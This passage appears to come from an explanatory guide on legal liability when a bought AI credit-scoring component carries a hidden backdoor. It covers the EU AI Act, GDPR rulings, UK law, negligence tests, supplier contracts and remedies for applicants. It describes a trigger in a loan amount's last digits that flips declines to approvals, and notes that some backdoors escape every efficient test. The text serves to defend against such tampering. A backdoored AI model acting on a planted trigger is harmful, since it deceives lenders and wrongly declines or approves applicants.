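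When the OCC issued *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also rescinded earlier documents, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, so more specific rules may follow. For now, a bank could follow the new guidance carefully without ever searching for a hidden trigger.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about this threat. It classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on "pre-trained components used in training".

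A lender that builds a scoring system from bought components and uses it under its own name is the *provider* and has the heaviest duties, including managing risks, documenting the system and keeping it secure. When a lender buys a complete credit-scoring system, the seller is normally the provider and the lender is the *deployer*. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

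These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives lenders some reason to install new components early.

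Article 25 requires the provider and anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Components published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A lender that downloads an open transaction encoder may therefore have full responsibility for the system and no right to assistance from anyone.

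Article 15 requires only that security measures be appropriate to the risks, so a provider could comply and still have an undetectable backdoor in its system. Once the high-risk duties apply, an applicant will be able to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and to complain to a regulator, but the Act gives her no right to compensation.

### EU rules on personal data and consumer credit

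EU applicants already have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or because the applicant consented, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article, so lenders should check the current text.

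In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and left the decision to the bank. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score. A vendor that sells such a score therefore owes duties directly to the applicant. It is uncertain whether the judgment, which concerned a probability of repayment, also covers an embedding of 512 numbers that means nothing until the lender's model uses it.

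In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

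The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. For a system with a hidden trigger, this is a better requirement than a list of reasons. If the lender tests different loan amounts to answer her, it might discover that changing the amount by a few dollars turns a decline into an approval. If it varies only income and debt, it will miss the trigger and give her a wrong explanation.

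From 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive also gives applicants a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. This right applies even if the rest of the decision is not automated, whereas Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. The review will help only if the reviewer disregards the disputed score.

Banks and many other financial firms must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. A firm remains fully responsible when it uses a technology supplier. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a way to leave. The Act does not cover every non-bank lender. It also may not apply to an encoder that a lender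 downloads once, because it concerns services that a supplier provides continuously.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction on automated decisions that the UK inherited from the GDPR, but kept the right to be told about such a decision, contest it and have a person intervene. Financial regulators let firms outsource work but still hold them responsible for it.

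The Equality Act 2010 still prohibits indirect discrimination, so the 40 applicants in the earlier example might have a claim in the UK that they lack under Regulation B. The lender could defend a practice that harms a protected group only if the practice was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. A secret trigger seems unlikely to meet that test.

An applicant first complains to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to respond, and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. The ombudsman can award compensation without the applicant having to prove a case in court.

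### Who should pay if no test could have found the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, so it is difficult to say what a lender did wrong by failing to find one. The options are to make the lender pay regardless of fault, make it pay only if it was careless, or make the supplier pay.

The best argument for strict responsibility, which holds the lender liable even if it was careful, is that the lender chose the component and profits from it, while the applicant had no say and cannot protect herself. The lender can spread the cost over thousands of loans. It also holds the evidence, so most applicants would recover nothing if they had to prove carelessness. The objection is that a careful lender would pay as much as a careless one. Lenders might then stop using third-party components, including those that help people with little credit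 history.

Those who prefer **liability for fault** argue that the law should not punish someone for failing to do the impossible. A well-known American test, from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats someone as negligent if they omitted a precaution whose burden $B$ was less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a component contains an undetectable backdoor, and that the backdoor would cost the lender $1.44 million, the loss in the earlier example of 200 triggered loans. The expected loss is then $1,440, so the lender would not be negligent for declining to spend $100,000 on a second component. But rounding the loan amount costs almost nothing and would have disabled a trigger in its last digits, so a lender that didn't round could be at fault even though it couldn't have detected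 the backdoor. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants whom the lender wrongly declines, which would justify spending more.

The case for **supplier liability** is that the supplier controls the training and keeps the records. A supplier that planted the backdoor cannot claim that nobody could have known about it, and even one that didn't was better placed than the lender to prevent the tampering. However, the supplier may be bankrupt, abroad, an anonymous publisher or a victim of its own employee. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not liable when an employee with a grudge leaked the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. A supplier could argue the same about an employee who planted a trigger for revenge.

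European law does not fill this gap. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026 and can hold the maker of a defective component liable without proof of fault. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a refused loan falls outside it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

The case for strict responsibility is strongest for correction. An applicant declined because of a trigger deserves a new decision and an accurate notice however careful the lender was, and both cost the lender little. For compensation, a sensible compromise is to require the lender to prove that it took reasonable care. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR similarly. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax agency, it held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but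 that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. The inadvertent-error defence in Regulation B places a similar burden on lenders for false notices.

### Contract terms that change who pays

A contract between lender and supplier cannot take away an applicant's rights against the lender, but it determines what the lender can examine and how much of its loss it can recover.

| Term | What to ask for | Effect after a trigger comes to light |
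|---|---|---|
| Audit access | The lender or an independent specialist may examine the code, weights and training records | The lender can look for the cause and show that it took care |
| Notice of changes | Warning before each new version, and continued access to old ones | The lender can test the update and replay past decisions |
| Incident reporting | Prompt notice of suspected tampering, including in models the supplier built on | The lender can suspend the component sooner |
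| Preservation of evidence | The supplier keeps its logs and data if the lender reports a suspected trigger | Investigators may be able to tell a fault from a planted rule |
| Indemnity | The supplier pays for losses from any undisclosed rule, whoever planted it | The lender need not prove carelessness or intent |

The wording of the indemnity matters most. If it covers only negligence, a supplier whose component contains an undetectable backdoor can say that it ran every reasonable test. A better clause would rely on a measurable result. For example, it might apply if a change with no bearing on credit reverses at least 20% of decisions in a sample of new applications, and at least five times as many as random values in the same fields do. The pattern in the earlier investigation would easily qualify, since it turned 471 of 500 declines into approvals, while random values turned only 14.

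Suppliers often limit their liability to a year's fees. If the lender loses $1.44 million and pays $120,000 a year in fees, it bears the remaining $1.32 million under such a limit. It should ask for a higher limit for hidden behaviour and check that the supplier has the insurance or assets to pay. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get any of this, and someone who publishes a free model will not sign a contract. In that case, the lender should assume it will bear the whole loss when deciding whether the component is worth using.

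### If an applicant was wrongly declined

In the United States, an applicant who suspects a mistake can take the following steps:

1. Request the reasons if the notice doesn't give them. She has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.
2. Compare the reasons with her own documents, and check her credit report for errors.
3. Send the lender any contradiction in writing and ask for a person to reassess the application. The lender may refuse, but the letter puts it on notice that its reasons may be false.
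4. Complain to the CFPB or the state attorney general, who may receive similar complaints from people she will never meet.
5. Consult a lawyer about a claim under ECOA, which she must normally bring within five years.

In the EU, she can instead ask the lender for human intervention and an explanation under the GDPR. The lender normally has a month to reply, and she can take an inadequate answer to the data protection authority or a court.

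The five-year limit for suing runs from the violation, not from the day anyone discovers the trigger. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months after the decision, so a lender could lawfully delete the records while almost three years remain to sue. A lender that suspects a trigger should immediately stop deleting these records.

An applicant who wins her lawsuit can recover her actual losses and legal costs. Punitive damages are limited to $10,000 for an individual, and for a class action to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If 50 people bring a class action against a lender with a net worth of $20 million, the limit is $200,000, or $4,000 each. Compensation for actual losses has no such limit, but someone who found a similar loan elsewhere the next day may have lost very little.

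Most victims will never complain, so the lender has to find them. It should rescore every application that the component helped to decline, not just those with the known pattern. It can then send corrected notices, invite people to update their details, and offer the loans it would have made. It should also refund the difference to those who paid too much.

### If a loan was wrongly approved

A borrower still owes the money, even if a trigger caused the approval. The lender's first task is to separate borrowers who knew about the trigger from those who did nothing wrong and whose details matched it by accident.

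It can be difficult to prove that an applicant knew about the trigger, because the application may be true in every detail. Asking for $12,037 instead of $12,000 is not a lie, as inventing an income would be. The lender would need other evidence of a scheme, such as a payment to the seller or messages about which digits to use. US banks that detect suspected fraud above certain amounts generally have 30 days to file a confidential report with the government, and they must not tell the customer about it.

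A lender should not cancel an innocent borrower's credit to correct its own mistake. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, a lender may not cancel a credit agreement or worsen its terms because it assessed the borrower's creditworthiness incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. In the US, a lender that closes one person's credit line or worsens its terms has generally taken an adverse action and must send a notice with accurate reasons.

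Some of these borrowers will be unable to repay. UK lenders must check that a loan is affordable, and the ombudsman can order them to refund interest and charges if they did not check properly. Lenders elsewhere may have no such duty for an ordinary personal loan, but they may recover more of the money by offering a longer term or lower payments before the borrower defaults.
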